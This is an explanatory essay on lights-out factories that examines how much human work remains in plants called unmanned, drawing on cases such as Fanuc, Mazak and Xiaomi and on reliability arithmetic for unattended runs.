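# Lights-out factories and the human work that remains in fully automated production

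## What a lights-out factory is, and which work people still do in it

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of a plant, that makes goods for a set period with nobody on the factory floor. Manufacturers also call this unmanned production, or call the plant a dark factory, because machines that follow a program don't need the lights on. A machine shop is a typical example. During the day, people clamp metal blanks into holders, check the cutting tools and load the programs. At night, computer-controlled machine tools cut the blanks into parts with nobody there. Very few factories run this way around the clock, and most that use lights-out production do so between staffed shifts or at weekends.

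Two Japanese firms, the robot maker Fanuc and the machine-tool maker Yamazaki, made the lights-out factory famous in the early 1980s. Companies have since announced unmanned production of other goods, including keyboards and smartphones. All of these plants still depend on residual work, which is the human work that an automated operation needs, wherever people do it and whoever employs them. It is hard to tell from an announcement how much residual work a factory has.

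### What a lights-out claim leaves open

The meaning of "unmanned" depends on which area of a factory is empty, how long it stays empty, where the people are during that time, and which staff the company counts.

The empty area may be a single cell (a machine or two with a robot to load them), a line, or a whole plant. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that could build copies of themselves, describes a partly lights-out manufacturer, the Californian machine-tool builder Haas Automation. Its machine shop cut parts in two shifts, and the second, at night, was essentially lights-out. Much of the company's other work was not, and it assembled the finished machines on one shift only.

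Unattended running time, which is how long a machine, line or plant keeps producing before a person has to act on it, varies even more. At a small machine-tool company in Leicester, England, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, an operator set up two machines at six in the evening and checked them at nine. The machines then ran alone for ten hours, until seven in the morning. At the far end of the range, *Direct input and output system*, a paper about materials handling at Fanuc, describes a system for 720 hours, or thirty days, of continuous unattended manufacturing. People call both "unmanned", but somebody came in every morning in Leicester, whereas a system that runs alone for a month needs a month's supply of material and somewhere to put the finished parts.

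IBM had a keyboard factory in Texas that Freitas and Merkle call totally lights-out. No one touched the keyboards during manufacture, but a few engineers and technicians stayed on site to support the machines, and drivers delivered raw materials and took away the finished goods. At other lights-out factories, the remaining workers may sit in a control room, work the day shift, or work for the machine supplier and come when needed.

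Headcounts are especially hard to establish because they depend heavily on who counts as a worker. In 1981 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, in *Japan builds factory with no workers*, quoted Mr Yamazaki, of the machine-tool firm, as saying that companies like his could move workers to other parts of the business when new technology came in. A machinist who moves to another department is still on the company's headcount but no longer on the factory's. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* opens at midnight in a dark Yamazaki plant in Nagoya, where machines were milling eight-ton castings and the only worker was a night watchman with a flashlight. A count of production workers would exclude him. Fanuc's robot factory of 1981, also famous as an unmanned plant, was to start with 100 supervisory staff.

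In an essay for the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Shimura recalls newspaper headlines announcing that people had vanished from chip factories too. But on a visit to a Matsushita factory at the time, Shimura saw about ten workers alongside about 100 automatic wire bonders, the machines that join a chip to its metal frame with fine wires. The workers carried the magazines of frames.

### Direct and indirect labour

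Factory accountants have long distinguished between direct and indirect labour. Direct labour is work on the product itself, such as loading, cutting, fitting and packing. Indirect labour is the work that keeps production possible, such as maintenance, engineering and planning. Companies usually automate direct labour, and a company can eliminate all of it and still employ many people.

A hypothetical plant employs 100 people to make pump housings. Seventy are direct workers. The other thirty are eight maintenance technicians, six engineers who write machine programs and design fixtures, five planners, four toolmakers, four quality staff and three managers. The owner replaces all seventy direct workers with robots, automatic carts and sensors. The plant now has more machinery to repair and program, so it needs twelve technicians instead of eight and ten engineers instead of six. The other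 sixteen jobs don't change. The plant makes as many housings as before with 38 people.

The owner can now truthfully say that nobody works on the product. If all 38 people work a single eight-hour day shift, the building is also dark for sixteen hours a day. Yet total employment has fallen by only 62 per cent. If the owner then hands maintenance to the machine builder under a service contract, the payroll drops to 26 and the plant looks more automated on paper, but the same twelve technicians do the same repairs for a different employer.

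Real plants also have some work left for people. In *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, Yamafuji (2009) writes that even if machines do all the direct work, a factory needs support staff to deal with trouble and restore production. Yamafuji calls this remaining post "a human island". One of the most frequent troubles is trivial: an assembly line stops briefly because a part did not feed properly. After studying such stoppages at one plant in each of seven companies and running simulations and experiments on a pilot plant, Yamafuji was confident that intelligent robots could replace the support staff too. Experiments on a pilot plant don't show how the robots would perform over years of commercial production, so this conclusion is closer to a forecast than a finding. It is still a reason not to assume that machines can't do indirect labour.

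### Six kinds of residual work

The work that remains is of six kinds: preparation, supervision, exception handling, maintenance, redesign, and decisions for which someone must answer.

Preparation means putting in place what a run needs before it begins, such as programs, tools, fixtures and raw material. The Leicester operator was doing this at six in the evening. Supervision means watching the run, on the floor or on a screen, and judging whether it is going as it should. The nine o'clock check was a small part of this.

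An exception is an event that the automatic routine does not resolve, such as a jammed part or a false alarm. Exception handling means finding out what happened and restarting production. Maintenance means keeping the machines fit to run and repairing them when they break. IBM's keyboard plant ran day and night, seven days a week, and its staff used the down time for scheduled maintenance and repair.

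Redesign changes the product or the process that makes it. Freitas and Merkle point out that nobody had automated the creation of automated lines, and that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes specially for a single product.

The last kind of work is making decisions, for example whether to ship a doubtful batch or restart a line after an accident. Software can recommend an answer, but if the decision turns out badly, a customer or a court will want to know who made it.

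In practice, these kinds of work overlap. Clearing a jam becomes a repair when the technician finds a bent gripper, and a redesign when the gripper bends every week. In a small shop, one machinist may do nearly all six kinds in a day, which is partly why people there rarely think of them as separate.

### Why a task stays human

People may still do a task because machines can't (necessity), because people do it more cheaply (cost), or because law, liability or company policy reserves it for them (choice).

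Wiring is a good example of work that people still do because it is hard to automate. Writing in 2004, Freitas and Merkle reported that electromechanical assembly, including the routing of wiring harnesses, remained largely manual. A harness is a bundle of cables that sags and twists, so its shape can differ each time a robot handles it. Machines had meanwhile become very good at placing rigid electronic components on circuit boards. The two jobs may look alike to an outsider, and the difference in how hard they are to automate has little to do with how much skill a person needs for them.

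Cost kept people doing work in chip fabrication plants that machines could have done. Freitas and Merkle write that semiconductor makers had dreamed of lights-out plants for two decades, and some had made respectable attempts, but the high price of integrating all the systems kept the practice from spreading. Automation later moved closer to 100 per cent because chipmakers needed to use their expensive equipment more fully and reduce contamination.

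Labour shortages can also affect the decision to automate. Japanese carmakers in the boom years struggled to find welders because the work was hard, dirty and dangerous. Kawasaki Robotics says in *A Project to Make Japan's First Domestically* that one of its early robots could do the work of ten experienced welders on the day shift and ten more at night. That is the manufacturer's own figure, but the shortage alone would explain why carmakers bought robots before other industries did.

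Many computer-controlled machine tools can run without constant attention, but machine shops commonly choose to keep a person near a running machine in case of an accident.

The three reasons for keeping a task human stop applying under different conditions. Necessity ends when a machine becomes able to do the task, and the cost advantage ends when machines become cheaper or workers become more expensive. Neither change directly affects a task that people keep by choice, which stays human until somebody changes the rule. For many tasks, more than one reason applies. An inspector at the end of a line may be there both because cameras miss certain defects and because the customer's contract requires a signature, so a better camera would remove only the first reason.

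Freitas and Merkle concluded that, as of 2004, "appropriate automation" was still more cost-effective than "total automation". If they were right, people still did much of the remaining work at that time because automating it was not cost-effective, and their conclusion can become outdated without any major invention.

### Where the goal came from

The ambition to run a factory without people is much older than the robot. *Automated manufacturing planning*, a paper on the state of that field, traces the word "automation" to D. S. Harder of the Ford Motor Company in late 1946, and plans for a completely automatic factory followed soon after. The paper also mentions a candidate for the first such factory, a continuous-process flour mill that Oliver Evans built near Philadelphia in 1784.

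In the 1970s M. Eugene Merchant, director of research planning at the American machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, predicted that a central computer would run complete manufacturing plants by 1985. He expected the "computer-integrated automatic factory" to be a full reality by 2000, according to the forecast reprinted in Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back*. Freitas and Merkle outline seven functions of his factory: product design, production planning, the forming of parts, materials handling, assembly, inspection, and the organisation of information. Merchant thus aimed to automate indirect as well as direct labour, though he allowed that people might do the design work remotely. The outline mentions maintenance only as a subject on which the central computer would keep data.

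Japan's government took the idea furthest. From 1973 to 1976, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported the study "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing". According to Freitas and Merkle, the study described a factory that could make about 2,000 different parts, 24 hours a day, with ten workers instead of about 750. A seven-year national research programme followed, with 12 billion yen (about $57 million) to develop what its planners called a "flexible manufacturing system complex". A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, joined by automatic transport, that can make several different parts. By 1980, three government institutes and twenty private companies were working on the methods.

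The planners removed nearly 99 per cent of the workforce and called the factory unmanned, but they still kept ten people, or about three at any hour across three shifts. They wanted the factory to be capable "of expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction", so they had set out to automate some of the indirect labour too. They kept a crew even though the plan existed only on paper, where broken tools and late deliveries could not disrupt it.

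AI companies now state targets for automating AI research, and "fully automated" is as ambiguous in a laboratory as in a factory. It could describe a laboratory where people do none of the work, or one where programs write all the code and run every experiment (roughly the direct labour of research) while people still repair the computers, look into strange results, choose the questions and answer for what the laboratory releases.

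## How a factory runs a shift with nobody present

By 1983 the Japanese machine-tool maker Yamazaki was running one shift in three without workers at its new plant in Florence, Kentucky, which traded as Mazak. Two journalists wrote about the plant two years apart, and their accounts together cover an unmanned night from the evening set-up to the next morning.

### One night in Florence, Kentucky

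*The Electronic Workplace* (White, 1983) describes a plant that used machining centres to bore holes in iron castings weighing about five tons. A machining centre is a computer-controlled machine tool that can drill, bore and mill a part, switching automatically between the cutting tools it stores. Two workers watched over a series of these machines during the first shift and rarely had to touch them, and two others took over for the second. At midnight the workers lined up enough castings for eight hours, turned out the lights and went home.

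During the night, computer-guided carts brought the castings to the machining centres and loaded them. Each machine bored its pattern of holes and changed its own tools. A cart then took the casting away so the machine could start on another. In the morning, the first shift turned on the lights and found the finished castings stacked on one side, ready for the assembly line.

Nobody came in if a machine had trouble. In the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*, Fenton Kohler, the vice president in charge of the plant, said in 1985 that the machines would first try to correct a problem automatically. If that failed, the machine would "shut down for the night". A machine that stopped at one in the morning therefore lost seven hours of production, compared with one hour if it stopped at seven. This works well if most machines get through most nights, but neither Kohler nor White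 gives a figure for how often they did.

Some manufacturers preferred to leave a broken machine alone until morning. *Working Without Workers*, a newspaper article, quotes a Mr Pierson, who didn't want people fiddling with the machines. He thought workers find ways to keep a process going and never fix the fault that stopped it. If they found the machine broken the next morning, they could look for the root cause.

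According to the Los Angeles Times, Mazak still needed people at the plant for intricate jobs that machines could not do, and it had a great demand for technicians. Only the machine shop had an automated third shift. Nobody was in the building between midnight and eight, so any assembly that needed people had to happen in the other sixteen hours.

Leaving the night shift unmanned also saved only two workers, since four people tended the machining centres over the other two shifts and the third could have been staffed in the same way. Mazak had already made most of its labour saving by having two people look after a whole series of machines. The main benefit of the unmanned shift was eight more hours of use a day from very expensive equipment. White reports that at about that time the aircraft maker Vought paid $8 million for a single automated machining cell and another $2 million to install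 it.

### Yamazaki's claim of 12 workers against 250

In 1981 Yamazaki's chief marketing manager told The Press that six people worked the first shift at the company's plant in Oguchi, Japan, and six the second, and that the factory then ran for eight hours with nobody on the premises. Four of the twelve were computer technicians. Yamazaki claimed that a conventional factory would have needed 250 workers on every shift.

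On these figures, staffing across three shifts fell from 750 people to twelve. Nearly all of the reduction came from cutting each shift from 250 people to six, and emptying the third shift removed only six more.

The comparison is hard to check. The Japanese government's 1970s study of unmanned manufacturing had also assumed a conventional factory of about 750 workers. This may be a coincidence, but the 250 could equally be an estimate of what a conventional plant would need rather than a count from a real one. Yamazaki was also trying to sell unmanned factories. Its managing director offered foreign industrialists one for about $20 million and expected a large delegation of European representatives the following month.

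It is also unclear who is counted among the twelve, but the figure probably covers the machining line and leaves out assembly, design and sales. The plant made machine tools and industrial lathes, and someone had to assemble them from the machined parts. Six people a shift, some of them computer technicians, could plausibly look after an automated machining line but could hardly have built the lathes too.

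A technician at Oguchi said that if something went wrong at night, the computers would have the robots repair it, and would shut down the line if the robots couldn't. According to Kohler, only the machine with the problem stopped at Florence. If the technician was speaking precisely, a single fault that the robots couldn't repair could end the night's production at Oguchi.

### Preparing for an unattended run

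An unattended run ends as soon as a machine lacks something a worker would normally supply, such as metal, a sharp tool, cutting fluid or room for finished parts.

At Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic actuators and valves, workers do most of the preparation on the day shift. They set up the lathes and "prove out" each job, which means checking that the machine makes the part correctly. The lathes then run all night and all weekend. A magazine holds enough metal bars for the run and feeds them into the lathe, and a collector or a robot takes away the finished parts. Kevin Cradduck, the company's director of operations, described this routine in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023).

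Proving out a job matters more when nobody will be there to notice a bad part and stop the lathe, because the lathe may repeat a mistake in its program until morning. Fabco-Air has automated some of this checking. Robots hand the parts to a camera system that measures them, and if a tool has broken, the system can stop the machine or set the suspect parts aside. It can also adjust the machine as a tool wears. But Fabco-Air makes many custom products in small quantities, so people have to set up and prove out many different jobs.

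At Athena 3D, a 3D-printing company in Arizona, a printer that finished a job after hours used to stand idle until an operator came in and changed the print bed, the plate on which the object is built. Sometimes 16 printers needed a clean bed. The company installed a robot arm that moves the full bed to a rack and inserts a clean one, and then the next job starts. Its technicians report making twice as many parts. This account comes from a case study by Fanuc, which made the robot, but the mechanism is plausible because the printers had needed a person for only one short task between jobs.

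Longer runs need more preparation. Mazak's British factory installed a lathe and a Fanuc robot to load it, and aimed to run the cell for 720 hours, or thirty days, without an operator. Dave Simkin, the factory's machining manager, said in *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) that the figure "runs off the lips quite easily" until one understands everything that has to keep going for that long. The factory had to allow for the level of cutting fluid, and it needed "sister tools", duplicates that the machine can switch to when a tool wears out. It also had to allow for changes of chuck jaws, the clamps that hold the part as it spins, because the jaws have to fit the part's diameter.

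Engineers also removed flat surfaces from some castings so that the robot could pick them up without orienting them first, and the lathe cut the flats later. Other castings had slots that the engineers couldn't remove, so they fitted the robot with a camera. Shafts with deep holes went to a second, manually loaded lathe because metal chips could clog the holes.

The second lathe had an operator for two eight-hour shifts a day, so someone was close to the "unmanned" cell for sixteen hours a day. Simkin saw no need to automate the second lathe, since someone had to be in the area anyway. Before the change, two operators per shift ran three machines in the area. Afterwards, one operator per shift was enough for the two lathes, and the factory had doubled its capacity for large turned parts. The article ends with a sales contact at Fanuc's British branch, which has an interest in making the cell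 look good, yet the article gives the 720 hours only as a target.

Fanuc has since automated some of the jobs on Simkin's list. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a factory, opened in June 2024, where machines change the chuck jaws and supply the cutting fluid. Its *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes another plant, started up in 2018, where robots pick raw workpieces out of bins and set them in place. Both descriptions are the company's own. If they are accurate, people had done this preparation because of cost or the limits of the machines at the time, and it did not have to remain human work.

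### Fanuc's unmanned factory of 1981

Fanuc makes robots and the electronic controls that guide machine tools. In January 1981, the company, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, started up the robot factory near Mount Fuji that made it famous. Freitas and Merkle call this the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry. The factory had 100 supervisory staff for its first year. Fanuc expected to have 200 people there within five years, by which time it expected annual output to have risen from about $70 million to $300 million. An ordinary machinery plant with the same output would have needed more than ten times as many people.

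A company spokesman described the working day more exactly to Cooper for *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper feature. The factory, the most famous unmanned factory of its day, ran around the clock, and staff were there for eight hours. For the rest of the time, one employee watched video cameras in case something went wrong. The factory used 30 robots, so if both sets of figures are right, it had about three people for every robot.

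The spokesman added that Fanuc had developed a robot to replace the night employee. It would monitor the other robots and switch off the plant if there was trouble. But in August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the factory still had one person on the floor at times. In 1987, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again*, one person at a TV screen supervised the night-time production of machine-tool parts. Either the robot didn't work well enough or Fanuc decided it wanted a person there.

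Vought's American cell had a similar arrangement. Its workers were to sit in an air-conditioned control booth, where they could read instruments and watch the carriers through a window. Nobody would be on the floor unless there was a problem, but the cell would not be unattended, as the Florence plant was after midnight.

The sources disagree about the factory's cost and output. Freitas and Merkle give the cost as $38 million and Cooper as $45 million, a gap that exchange rates might explain. Cooper reported an output of 350 robots a month in 1981, but two years later The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Fanuc was about to double its output to about 185 a month, which implies that it had been making only about 90. The 350 may have been the factory's planned capacity, so it is not good evidence of what an unmanned factory produced.

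The unmanned work was also narrower than the phrase "robots making robots" implies. In its company brochure, FANUC (2024) dates the Fuji factory to 1980 and claims "unmanned machining during nights". *The practical approach to an unmanned FMS operation*, a paper on the factory's flexible manufacturing system, likewise describes an industrial robot combined with a computer-controlled machine tool for unmanned machining. Machining produces a robot's parts, which then have to be assembled. If only the machining ran unattended, people probably assembled the parts during the eight hours when staff were in the building.

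### The motor plant and the reported failure

Fanuc automated assembly further in a separate $32 million plant for electric motors. By about 1982 this plant, which Fortune calls fully automated, was assembling 10,000 motors a month. In 1987 it had 130 robots and 70 workers and made 18,000 a month. Fortune reports that it needed a tenth as many workers as a conventional plant, after Fanuc redesigned the motors to have far fewer parts.

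Fortune does not explain what the 70 workers did. They may have loaded parts, repaired robots or done assembly steps that the robots couldn't, and how automated the plant was depends heavily on which. The company's chief executive, Seiuemon Inaba, said that the whole complex had slightly more robots than production workers. It had more than 400 robots and 1,700 employees, so roughly 1,300 employees, or three-quarters of the staff, were research engineers, administrators and salesmen.

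Freitas and Merkle write that Fanuc's first unmanned factory was economically unsuccessful, that Fanuc eventually shut it down, and that it was "reborn" in April 1998. They rely on Toth-Fejel for the failure, and other accounts of the company don't confirm it. Fanuc was expanding its robot production in 1983. In 1987 its factories were still running at night, and its pre-tax profit was 28 per cent of sales in a bad year for the industry. This doesn't rule out the failure, since a profitable company can have an unprofitable factory, and Fanuc could have closed the plant after 1987.

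Fanuc's own chronology includes neither a closure nor a reopening. Companies tend to leave failures out of such lists, so the missing closure is only weak evidence that none happened. The missing reopening is stronger evidence, because the list includes a service call centre in 1996 and a joint venture in Shanghai in 1997.

The 1998 date may simply be when Fanuc added automated assembly, not when it revived a failed factory. The unmanned work of 1981 was machining, whereas in the new plant that Freitas and Merkle describe, a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots, using a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct errors in position. Until better evidence turns up, the failure is best treated as unconfirmed.

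### The claim of thirty days without supervision

The claim people repeat most often about Fanuc is that its factory can run unsupervised for as long as thirty days. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), an article from the American trade association AMT, includes this claim and also states that Fanuc has been a lights-out factory since 2001 and builds about 50 robots every 24 hours. The article cites no source for these claims. Two years later, Machine Design attributed the same figures to "one estimate".

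The claim appears to go back to 2002, when, according to FANUC, it put into practical use "robot cells" that could run for 720 hours without people. FANUC uses these cells to machine parts, so the 720 hours is how long a cell could run, not a whole factory building robots.

Reports from the time give shorter periods. Freitas and Merkle write that in June 2002 Fanuc announced a robot cell for 72 hours of unmanned machining, and in March 2003 a system that could machine around the clock for seven days. The 72 may be a misprint for 720, or Fanuc may have been selling customers a more modest version of what it used itself. By 2008 the 720-hour figure was established in trade journals. It was the target for the lathe in Mazak's British factory, and *Direct input and output system* gave it for Fanuc's unattended manufacturing system.

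That paper is based on an interview with Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, the engineer who created the system's materials handling. According to the paper, most writers on Fanuc's unmanned factory had concentrated on the robots and forgotten how material reached them. The name of Mori's invention, "direct input and output", refers to the movement of material into and out of production.

In Fanuc's current machining plants, an automatic warehouse stores raw workpieces and sends them to the machining cells, where a robot loads each one into the machine and removes it after machining. In the newest plant, the cleaning, inspection and shipping of parts are also automatic. Nobody has to bring a pallet to each machine at the start of a shift, and a cell can keep running as long as the warehouse has workpieces to send and room for the finished parts.

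The lathe in Mazak's British factory made 300 parts a month, or one every 2.4 hours if it ran all the time. Its castings weighed up to 140 kilograms each, so a month's supply could weigh as much as 42 tonnes. The lathe's cell took castings from stacks on a conveyor, and somebody had to bring new stacks. A plant with dozens of cells needs a warehouse to supply them.

Storage limits Fanuc's assembly of robots as well. A 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek report, excerpted by Hot Air (2017), described factories on the Fanuc campus where hundreds of robots built other robots around the clock, "stopping only when no storage space remains". The writer visited the campus but admitted getting little more than a glimpse of it, too little to establish how long the robots ran without help.

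Another visitor did see someone at work. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes joining a busload of customers that year in one of the 20 factories on the site. The machines ran in long untended rows. One worker stood among them with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, and the sight was so unusual that the whole group turned to look. One visit can't show how many people normally worked there, but it fits with a factory where people do maintenance and almost no direct labour.

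Fanuc claims less for its plants than the articles that repeat the thirty-day figure. Its 2024 brochure says its machining factories can run unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends". Robots assemble robots and move them to an automatic test area. In the factory for small machine tools, though, people and collaborative robots assemble spindles side by side, and in the injection-moulding machine factory they assemble heavy units together. The brochure mentions 720 hours, or thirty days, only as something the 2002 cells made possible, and it records no run of that length. A month-long run would also require machines that hardly ever break down.

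Fanuc's factory for sheet-metal cabinets shows how difficult the last part of full automation has been, even for a company that makes the robots. It opened in 2000, and *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes it as the company's "first attempt at full automation". The phrase may refer only to cabinets, but if Fanuc meant it literally, it doesn't regard its 1981 factory as fully automated. The first building had inefficient parts handling and minor stoppages. Fanuc put up a second building in 2011 with a new layout and buffer stocks, added a third in 2016, and has been running a renewed version of the first since 2022. Fanuc aims to run this latest version for long hours "with minimal staff".

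### Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping

The best-known dark factory of the mid-2020s is a smartphone plant that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi began operating in Changping, a district of Beijing, in early 2024. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024), based on information from the district government, reports that the plant covers 81,000 square metres and can make around 10 million phones a year. Robots were to do "the majority of the work".

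Phones are an ambitious product for a factory of this kind. According to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, a phone is small, its parts have to fit very precisely, and it has to look good when it reaches the customer. The castings at Florence, by contrast, were heavy, rigid pieces of iron that needed holes made in them.

Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made a stronger claim than the district government. New Atlas quotes him as saying that the factory has 11 production lines and that "100% of the key processes are automated". But Xiaomi can decide which processes count as key, so the claim could be true however much human work remains in the others.

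The qualification soon disappeared from news reports. In September 2024 The Asia Business Daily's *Xiaomi's 'Dark Factory' Gains Attention Abroad* described nearly 100 per cent automation on all lines as involving no human workers. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, wrote that the plant ran 24 hours a day "without any human presence". BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* also said the plant operated without any workers on site. The claim about Fanuc's thirty days similarly expanded from machining cells to a whole factory.

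Pictures from the plant contradict the stronger claims about its automation. New Atlas noticed that a Xiaomi publicity video shows a few people in gowns and caps working in the factory's "war room". *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, a photo report from VnExpress, which also published Lam's article, shows robots moving devices between stages and machines testing the phones. But people still load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and they move the assembled phones to the packaging equipment.

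These jobs are at the two ends of the process, as they were at Florence. Workers there lined up eight hours of castings and left. But if the Changping plant really runs around the clock, it has no staffed day shift to prepare for an empty night, so people have to load components while production continues. They might be able to leave for a few hours at a time, depending on how much the machines can hold. Neither Xiaomi's claims nor the news reports give an unattended running time.

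Reports of the factory's speed are also inconsistent. Ten million phones a year is roughly one every three seconds, the rate New Atlas gives. All About Industries and BGR report one phone per second, which would be more than 31 million a year, three times the stated capacity. The six seconds in VnExpress's headline would mean about 5 million a year if it referred to the whole plant. Only the three-second figure fits the stated capacity, and it requires each of the 11 lines to finish a phone about every 35 seconds.

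There seems to be no public figure for how many people work at Changping. Loaders, packaging workers and war-room staff work there, and a plant with this much machinery also needs technicians, but the total could be a few dozen or many hundreds. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can work out how much labour the automation saved. All About Industries notes that Xiaomi "initially" often called the plant a dark factory, but "highly automated" would be a safer description.

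The table compares these plants by which area was empty, for how long, where the people were and which staff the published figures count.

| Plant | Empty area | Time without people | Where the people were | Staff in the published figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamazaki, Oguchi, 1981 | Whole plant | Eight hours a night | At home | 12 over two shifts, probably for the machining line only | The Press |
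| Fanuc robot factory, 1981 | Factory floor, for machining | One or two shifts in three | One employee watching video screens | 100 supervisory staff planned for the first year | Freitas and Merkle; Cooper |
| Mazak, Florence, 1983–85 | Whole plant; only the machine shop kept running | Midnight to 8 a.m. | At home | Four over two shifts, for the machining centres only | White; Los Angeles Times |
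| Fanuc motor plant, 1987 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 70 workers, tasks not stated | Fortune |
| Fanuc machining cells, from 2002 | Individual cells | Up to 720 hours claimed | Not stated | None given | FANUC |
| Mazak, Britain, 2008 | One cell | Target of 720 hours | At the next lathe for two shifts a day | One operator per shift for both lathes | *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* |
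| Fabco-Air, Florida, 2023 | Lathes | Nights and weekends | At home, with machine data on their phones | None given | Machine Design |
| Xiaomi, Changping, from 2024 | Parts of the production lines | Not stated | Loading components, moving phones to packaging, in the war room | None given | VnExpress; New Atlas |

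## Maintenance, and how long a plant can run without it

How long a plant can run without people depends on how often its machines stop and how much of the plant stops with them. A plant with enough material for a month may still stop on the first night because a bearing seizes or dirt covers a sensor.

### How failures add up

Engineers describe a machine's reliability with two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one breakdown to the next. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a breakdown until the machine runs again, including the wait for someone to come. Together they give the machine's availability, which is the share of time when it is able to run:

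availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A machine that runs for an average of 500 hours between failures and takes an average of one hour to repair is available 99.8 per cent of the time. If nobody is around and each stop lasts eight hours, it is still available 98.4 per cent of the time, so waiting for a technician only slightly reduces the availability of a single machine.

Waiting for repairs reduces availability far more on a production line than on a single machine. Suppose a line has 50 stations in series with no stock of parts between them, so that one failure stops everything. If each station has a mean time between failures of 500 hours, the line stops on average once every 10 hours of running. With one-hour repairs, it is available 91 per cent of the time (10/11). If waiting extends each stop to eight hours, availability falls to 56 per cent (10/18), although the machines break down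 no more often per hour of running.

To work out the chance of a run with no stop at all, engineers often assume a constant failure rate. A station is then as likely to fail in the next hour whether a technician repaired it yesterday or a year ago. The chance that one station runs for T hours without failing is exp(−T/MTBF), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. All N stations have to get through, so their chances multiply:

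chance of a clean run = exp(−N × T / MTBF)

For the 50 stations and an eight-hour night, the exponent is −0.8 and the chance of running without a stop is 45 per cent, so the line stops on more than half of nights. Over 720 hours, the length of run that Fanuc claims for its machining cells, the exponent is −72 and the chance is practically zero. For a 90 per cent chance of running 720 hours without a stop, every station would need an MTBF of about 340,000 hours, or 39 years.

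The same 50 machines would do much better working independently, each with its own supply of material. If any machine that fails stays down until the run is over, the average share of the run for which a machine works is (MTBF/T) × (1 − exp(−T/MTBF)), or about 99 per cent over eight hours and 53 per cent over 720 hours. Only about 12 of the 50 would still be running at the end of the month, but all 50 together would have made more than half of a full month's output. The line, also left alone, would make 69 per cent of a full night's output and 1.4 per cent of a full month's. This is probably one reason why lights-out production has suited machine shops, where each lathe or machining centre can work alone.

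Even 53 per cent compares well with machine use in many staffed shops. Ayres (1989), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, reports that machines in a typical job shop, which makes parts in small batches, cut metal only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent in mass production. Holidays, shutdowns and unworked shifts accounted for much of the rest. The owner of such a shop could gain a lot from running machines unattended at night, even if several stopped before morning.

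The 500 hours in the example is invented, but it is close to the mean time between failures of robots when the first unmanned factories opened. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) gives 400 hours for the commercial robots available in 1980. Fanuc's 1981 factory used 30 robots. At 400 hours each, one of them would have broken down about every 13 hours, and the chance that all 30 kept working through the 16 hours a day when the staff were away would have been 30 per cent. Fanuc's own robots may have been better than average, and one broken robot did not necessarily stop the others. But at a failure rate close to this, it made sense to pay someone to watch the cameras at night.

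The formula is less exact in practice because failure rates are not constant. New and freshly repaired machines often have faults that show up early, and old ones wear out. A manufacturer's MTBF may also count only breakdowns, but a part that does not feed properly can stop a line without anything being broken. Unattended running time depends on the average time between stops that need a person, which can be much shorter than the MTBF.

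### What buffers, spare machines and self-recovery change

A buffer is a stock of half-finished parts between two stations. When one station stops, the next can keep working until the stock runs out, and the one before it can keep working until the buffer is full. Half an hour of stock keeps the next station running through any stop shorter than that, which may be enough when a technician is nearby. But at night a stop that needs a person lasts until morning, so a buffer has to cover many hours to be of much use.

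Suppose the owner of the 50-station line divides it into five sections of ten stations and puts a buffer between adjacent sections, each holding a night's stock with room for another night's. Each section now has an 85 per cent chance of a clean night. The last section, which determines how much leaves the plant, delivers on average 92 per cent of a full night's output, compared with 69 per cent before. This arrangement requires extra stock and floor space, and the day shift has to bring the buffers back to their starting level. An unattended month would require each buffer to hold a month's work.

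Another option is to put two machines at every station, each able to do the whole job, so that a station stops only if both fail. This raises the chance of a night without a stoppage from 45 to 99 per cent. It hardly helps over a month, because at any one station there is a 58 per cent chance that both machines fail. The plant also has twice as many machines to repair. If all 100 run, one breaks down every five hours on average, so the plant has fewer stoppages at night but needs more maintenance during the day. The "sister tools" at Mazak's British factory applied the same idea at lower cost by duplicating only the part that wears out fastest.

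Self-recovery means the machine clears a stop itself, for example by dropping a badly gripped part and picking up the next one. If machines can clear nine stops in ten, the average time between stops that need a person rises from 500 to 5,000 hours at each station. The chance of a night without such a stop is then 92 per cent, but the chance of a month without one is less than one in a thousand. To raise the monthly figure to 90 per cent by self-recovery alone, the machines would have to clear all but about one stop in 680.

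Spare machines and self-recovery do far more together than either does alone, as the table shows for the 50-station line.

| Arrangement | Chance of a clean 8 hours | Chance of a clean 720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One machine per station, MTBF of 500 hours | 45% | Practically zero |
| Two machines per station | 99% | Practically zero |
| One machine per station, clearing nine stops in ten | 92% | 0.07% |
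| Two machines per station, clearing nine stops in ten | Over 99.9% | 40% |

The combined figure is optimistic because it assumes machines fail independently. A power cut, dirty cutting fluid or a software fault can stop both machines in a pair at once.

### The work itself

Maintenance staff replace tools, clean and calibrate machines, overhaul them on a schedule, and diagnose and repair breakdowns. Tool replacement is the easiest of these jobs to automate because wear is fairly predictable and the steps are always the same. Machining centres were changing their own tools long before 1980, though people still have to buy the new tools, measure them and load them into the magazine.

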